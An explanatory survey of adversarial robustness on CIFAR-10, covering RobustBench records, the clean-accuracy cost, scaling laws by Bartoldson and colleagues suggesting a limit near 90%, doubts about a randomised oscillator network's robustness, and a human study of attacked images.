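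How well a gain holds outside the benchmark also depends on its cause. Li and colleagues found that training on added images improved robustness to unfamiliar attacks more than the usual trend predicts. Larger networks also improved it, but much less than their higher CIFAR-10 scores would suggest.

A few methods did unexpectedly well. One 2020 network was trained with hypersphere embedding, which rescales a network's features and weights to a fixed length. It scores only 53.84% on CIFAR-10 but 46.20% against the other attacks, over ten points more than Wang and colleagues' network. This could be a real advantage that the leaderboard doesn't measure. However, Li and colleagues used fixed attacks, and unusual designs have often seemed robust only until somebody adapted an attack to them.

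### The price in clean accuracy

A network that scores well under attack can still be a poor choice if it makes too many mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from the leaderboard with that of ordinary classifiers. The table shows the average difference in points, first from the best ordinary classifier for the dataset and then from one with the same or a similar architecture. The last column includes only exact architecture matches, with their number in brackets.

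| List | Models | Best ordinary | Same or similar architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 98 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 38 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 30 | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30) |

Bunzel found an architecture match for 184 models, but 94 of the matches are approximate. For example, he compares the WRN-70-16, which has no published result from ordinary training, with a much smaller WRN-40-8. The approximate matches make little difference on CIFAR-10 but change the CIFAR-100 average by 3.5 points. One figure caption in the paper puts every CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.49%, so the tables are the safer source.

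Comparing robust models with the best ordinary classifier overstates the accuracy lost to robustness itself. On ImageNet that classifier is CoCa, which was trained on a huge collection of outside images and captions, while 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional data. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, and the average loss is still 8.52 points.

These averages also include many older networks. The WRN-28-10 shows the change over time more clearly, because Bunzel gives the clean accuracy of that exact architecture with ordinary training, 96.0%. Carmon and colleagues' robust version was 6.31 points below that in 2019, and Wang and colleagues' was 3.56 points below it in 2023. Robust accuracy for this architecture rose by 7.78 points over the same period. Part of the improvement in both scores came from added training images that the ordinary network did not have.

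Whether robustness is worth the remaining loss of accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labels 99.50% of clean images correctly and every attacked image incorrectly, and that all mistakes are equally harmful. The 2017 baseline would then make fewer mistakes than that classifier only if an attacker altered more than about 22% of the images. For the 2024 record holder, the threshold is about 7%.

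## Where did the curves flatten, and why?

On CIFAR-10, the best score among listed networks trained only on the dataset's own 50,000 images has risen by less than one point since October 2020, probably because they had too few images. Among listed networks that also used generated images, the best score rose until April 2024 and then stopped. This seems to be because each further point takes so much computation that few groups try for it.

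### Training on 50,000 images

In October 2020, Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16 had the best score without added images. Three later papers on RobustBench each set a new best score: *LTD* (2021), *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) and *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024).

| Year | Paper | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
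| 2021 | *LTD* | WRN-34-20 | 86.03% | 57.71% |
| 2022 | *Scaling Adversarial Training* | WRN-34-10 | 85.32% | 58.04% |
| 2024 | *Data filtering* | WRN-34-20 | 86.10% | 58.09% |

The total gain is 0.95 points, or 95 test images, about twice the standard error of a single score. With generated images, the best score rose by about nine points between March 2021 and April 2024.

The leaderboard makes progress without added images look slower than it was because it omits the 60.07% that Rebuffi and colleagues reached with CutMix in 2021 and the 61.10% of the best RobustResNet from 2022. Much smaller networks also reached similar scores. The WRN-34-10 in the table has about a sixth of the parameters of the 2020 network. Another WRN-34-10, from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), scores 57.81% under attack and 88.71% on clean images, which is 3.42 points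 above the 2020 network's clean accuracy.

Even so, 50,000 images seem to limit what training can achieve. Longer training leads to robust overfitting, and a network seven times larger adds only two or three points. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a similar pattern in 1-Lipschitz networks, which can be proven robust because their output never changes by more than their input does. With the number of images fixed, both clean and provable accuracy levelled off as training got longer. Each doubling of the number of images helped, but by less than the one before.

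Competition probably matters too. Once a million generated images could add six points, a group that wanted a high rank had little reason not to use them.

### Fewer entries, but not only that

Bunzel found no model on this list published after 2024, but sorting the 98 models on RobustBench by publication date shows that the decline began earlier:

| Publication year | Models |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 |
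| 2019 | 18 |
| 2020 | 25 |
| 2021 | 23 |
| 2022 | 17 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 10 |
| 2025–2026 | 0 |

The record started rising again in 2023 after a long standstill, even though only four models date from that year. Two papers with large training runs were enough to raise it. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to whether the record will rise, and it matters more whether anybody attempts a run of that size.

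### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent results outside the leaderboard come from smaller experiments. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) studies training with one-step attacks, which takes little computation. Its WRN-28-10 scores 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, which is below the 2017 baseline. Gonçalves and colleagues report 47.28% for a ResNet-18 trained with plain PGD and their rescaling module, while a 2022 ResNet-18 on the leaderboard scores 52.48% without added images.

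*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) claims 76.63% robust accuracy for a network that never trained on attacked images, which would be above the record.

| Result | Network | Added images | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Song and colleagues | vision transformer | 50 million generated | 74.97% |
| Pan and Yao, averaged weights | ResNet-18 | none | 50.49% |
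| Gonçalves and colleagues | ResNet-18 | none | 47.28% |
| *Catastrophic Overfitting* | WRN-28-10 | none | 42.43% |
| Habibi and colleagues | oscillator network | none | 76.63% (different attack) |

The network of Habibi and colleagues represents image features as oscillators, which are arrows of fixed length. Each arrow turns in several small steps, pulled by the image and neighbouring arrows, so if a perturbation affects only a few arrows, the rest may correct it. The arrows start in random directions, and Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers with random behaviour from the leaderboard.

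Because of this randomness, Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack that runs two gradient attacks, averaging each gradient over 20 random runs, and leaves out FAB and Square Attack. They also attacked the network with adversarial examples made on a separate ResNet-50, which lowered its accuracy to 70.59%. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most about 70.6%, below the record of 73.71%.

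The success of borrowed adversarial examples is a warning sign of gradient masking, as it was with thermometer encoding. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the score further. In support of their claim, they note that Square Attack did worse than the gradient attacks, leaving 81.81% accuracy. But Square Attack relies on the network's output scores, and random variation in those scores could make the attack less effective.

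The design is also extremely sensitive to the number of dimensions. Robust accuracy fell from 76.63% with arrows in two dimensions to 0.03% with arrows in four, while clean accuracy rose from 86.81% to 92.06%. Habibi and colleagues offer only an untested conjecture about the cause. Training took about 358 times less computation than for the 2024 record, so the method would be very important if it stayed robust against an attack designed for it.

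Of these five results, only the vision transformer combined a large network with tens of millions of generated images, and its reported score is higher than the leaderboard's record. Others may have tried, since failed attempts often go unpublished, but the available evidence makes it more likely that few tried at this scale than that many tried and failed.

### A formula for the remaining loss

That shortage is understandable given the size of the runs needed. To estimate that size, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 1.65 (the best) to 35.54 (the worst). Each network saw nearly every image only once, so the results reflect the value of new images rather than repeated ones.

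With the effect of image quality written out, the formula they fitted for the loss L is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\eta}$$

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training images. L is the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10's test images under a 40-step PGD attack. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as D grows. The third is the loss that would remain however large N and D became.

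The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and η = 0.16. Doubling the network or the number of images therefore cuts the corresponding term by only about 15%. Because η is positive, worse images raise the floor, which is 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.65. Because ζ is negative, adding images helps less when their quality is poor.

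Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted the constants A, B, E, α and β to 40 runs on images from the best generator, then fitted ζ and η to runs on three other sets of images. The formula also accurately predicted losses for two held-out sets of images. They excluded small networks trained on many good images, because these had too little capacity and did worse than the formula predicts. Including them would have changed E only from 0.48 to 0.49.

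### The best use of a fixed budget

A training run takes about 7,822 × N × D operations. This number is high partly because adversarial training needs the equivalent of 27 forward passes for each image, compared with three in ordinary training. Ten attack steps take 20 of the 27, and the clean prediction and the TRADES loss take the other seven.

If C is the total number of operations, minimising L for a fixed C gives

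$$N^* \propto C^{0.48}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{0.52}$$

With ten times the computation, the best choice is a network about 3.0 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images. But when the images are poor, with an FID of 35.54, a simpler fit gives exponents of 0.73 for the network and 0.27 for the images, so most of the extra computation should go into a larger network.

By this measure, Wang and colleagues' 2023 network, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training run. The WRN-82-8 that beat it scored 71.59% with 79 million parameters. It can process about 3.4 times as many images with the same computation, and it needs less than a third of the computation to classify an image. In another run, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the 2023 score with 20% less training computation.

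A network trained on 300 million generated images, with no CIFAR-10 photographs mixed in, reached 71.7% robust accuracy and beat the 2023 record. The image generators had been trained on those photographs.

The current record of 73.71% belongs to a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million samples. Training took about 1.43 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, roughly seven times as many as for the 2023 network. RobustBench lists 300 million generated images because it counts each image once, and three generators each produced 100 million different images. The 500 million samples include repeats, since the network went through two of these sets about one and a half times and the third about twice. The number of passes was slightly lower than this because one sample in eight was a real CIFAR-10 photograph.

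### A limit near 90%

To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results of their training runs:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

With unlimited computation and perfect images, L falls to 0.48 and robust accuracy reaches 89.8%. The table applies the published constants to smaller budgets, each split optimally between network size and images. The constants are rounded, so the results are approximate.

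| Training computation | Images with FID 1.65 | Perfect images |
|---|---|---|
| Current record | 73.7% | 78.3% |
| 10 times as much | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| 100 times as much | 77.9% | 83.1% |
| 1,000 times as much | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| 10<sup>30</sup> operations | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| Unlimited | 83.7% | 89.8% |

The next three tenfold increases in computation would add about 2.4, 1.8 and 1.4 points. These diminishing returns are probably the best explanation for the standstill since 2024. A group using the same method would need several times the computation used for the current record to beat it by a clear margin.

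Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to the limit would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, about 700 million times the computation used for the current record. That would take 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024 roughly 3,000 years. The published constants imply a network with around 3 trillion parameters, trained on about 45 trillion images. Better images would help much sooner, since perfect ones would add 4.6 points with no more computation than the record used.

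### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The formula works well slightly beyond the runs it was fitted to. It predicts 73.7% robust accuracy for the record network, which took about six times as much computation as the largest of those runs. This prediction is for a PGD attack, which usually leaves accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does, so the network did perhaps a point better than predicted. But 10<sup>30</sup> operations is about four billion times the largest run in the fit, and a good prediction at six times is little evidence that the formula holds that far out.

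The limit also depends on the kind of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues tried three approaches, and the simplest was a power law for the lowest loss at each budget, with no floor at all. The third had a floor and allowed for earlier overfitting on poor images. For a budget of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and images with an FID of 1.76, the three approaches give quite different results, here converted to accuracy with the same straight line:

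| Approach | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 0.50 | 88% |
| The formula above | 0.61 | 80% |
| Formula with earlier overfitting | 0.63 | 79% |

Without a floor, accuracy approaches 90% with 100,000 times less computation than the estimate of 10<sup>30</sup>, and it would keep rising. Only the two formulas that include a floor produce a plateau, and they put it at different heights. For perfect images, the third approach gives a floor of 0.52, which corresponds to 86.8% accuracy instead of 89.8%.

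Converting loss to accuracy adds more uncertainty. A straight line fits the observed results closely (R² = 0.98), but it gives 126% accuracy at a loss of zero, so the true relationship must curve somewhere. Nobody knows whether it is still straight at a loss of 0.48. The quality term is also extrapolated to an FID of zero, while the best images in the experiments had an FID of 1.65.

All the networks in the fit were WideResNets trained in largely the same way. The formula gives no reason to expect the same limit for other designs, and the vision transformer's reported 74.97% may already be an exception. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, adding images without enlarging the network eventually stopped helping, which is further evidence of diminishing returns. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) also cites the work of Bartoldson and colleagues and an earlier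 scaling study as evidence that scale alone won't fully solve the problem for images, which is a much safer conclusion than a limit of exactly 90%.

### When people get the attacked images wrong

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with the 2,629 test images that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The people later labelled the original images too.

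An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. One horse, for example, had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images were too unclear to recognise.

On average, people labelled just under 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed people would label the other 7,371 test images correctly, which gives an estimated human score of 90.46%. This is close to the 89.8% from the formula, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both numbers depend on uncertain assumptions.

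The three raters were all members of the research team, and they are too few to represent people in general. The images came from attacks on one network, and a search for changes that fool people might lower the human score. The assumption about the other 7,371 images could also be too generous, because an attack can make an image hard for people to recognise without fooling the network.

Some of the human errors were not caused by the attack. Human accuracy on the original images was only roughly 89%, about 25 points higher than on the attacked versions, because many of these small photographs are hard to recognise. Without any attack, the same calculation would give a human score of about 97%. The network also mislabels 632 of the 2,629 images even without an attack. AutoAttack normally skips such images, so if the study followed the usual procedure, almost a quarter of the images it counted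 as attacked were unaltered.

Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. Part of the network's gain comes from the selection method, since the network had failed on every image removed. A fairer benchmark would use raters from outside the team and attacks on several networks to choose which images to remove.

Invalid images can't explain why the record stopped at 73.71%. Even if no classifier could label those 727 images correctly, the network also fails on 1,902 that people could recognise, which leaves 19 points to gain. Invalid images could still slow progress by making training less effective. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that the ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. Training on many such images with their original labels would teach the network wrong labels, but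 nobody has yet counted how common they are.
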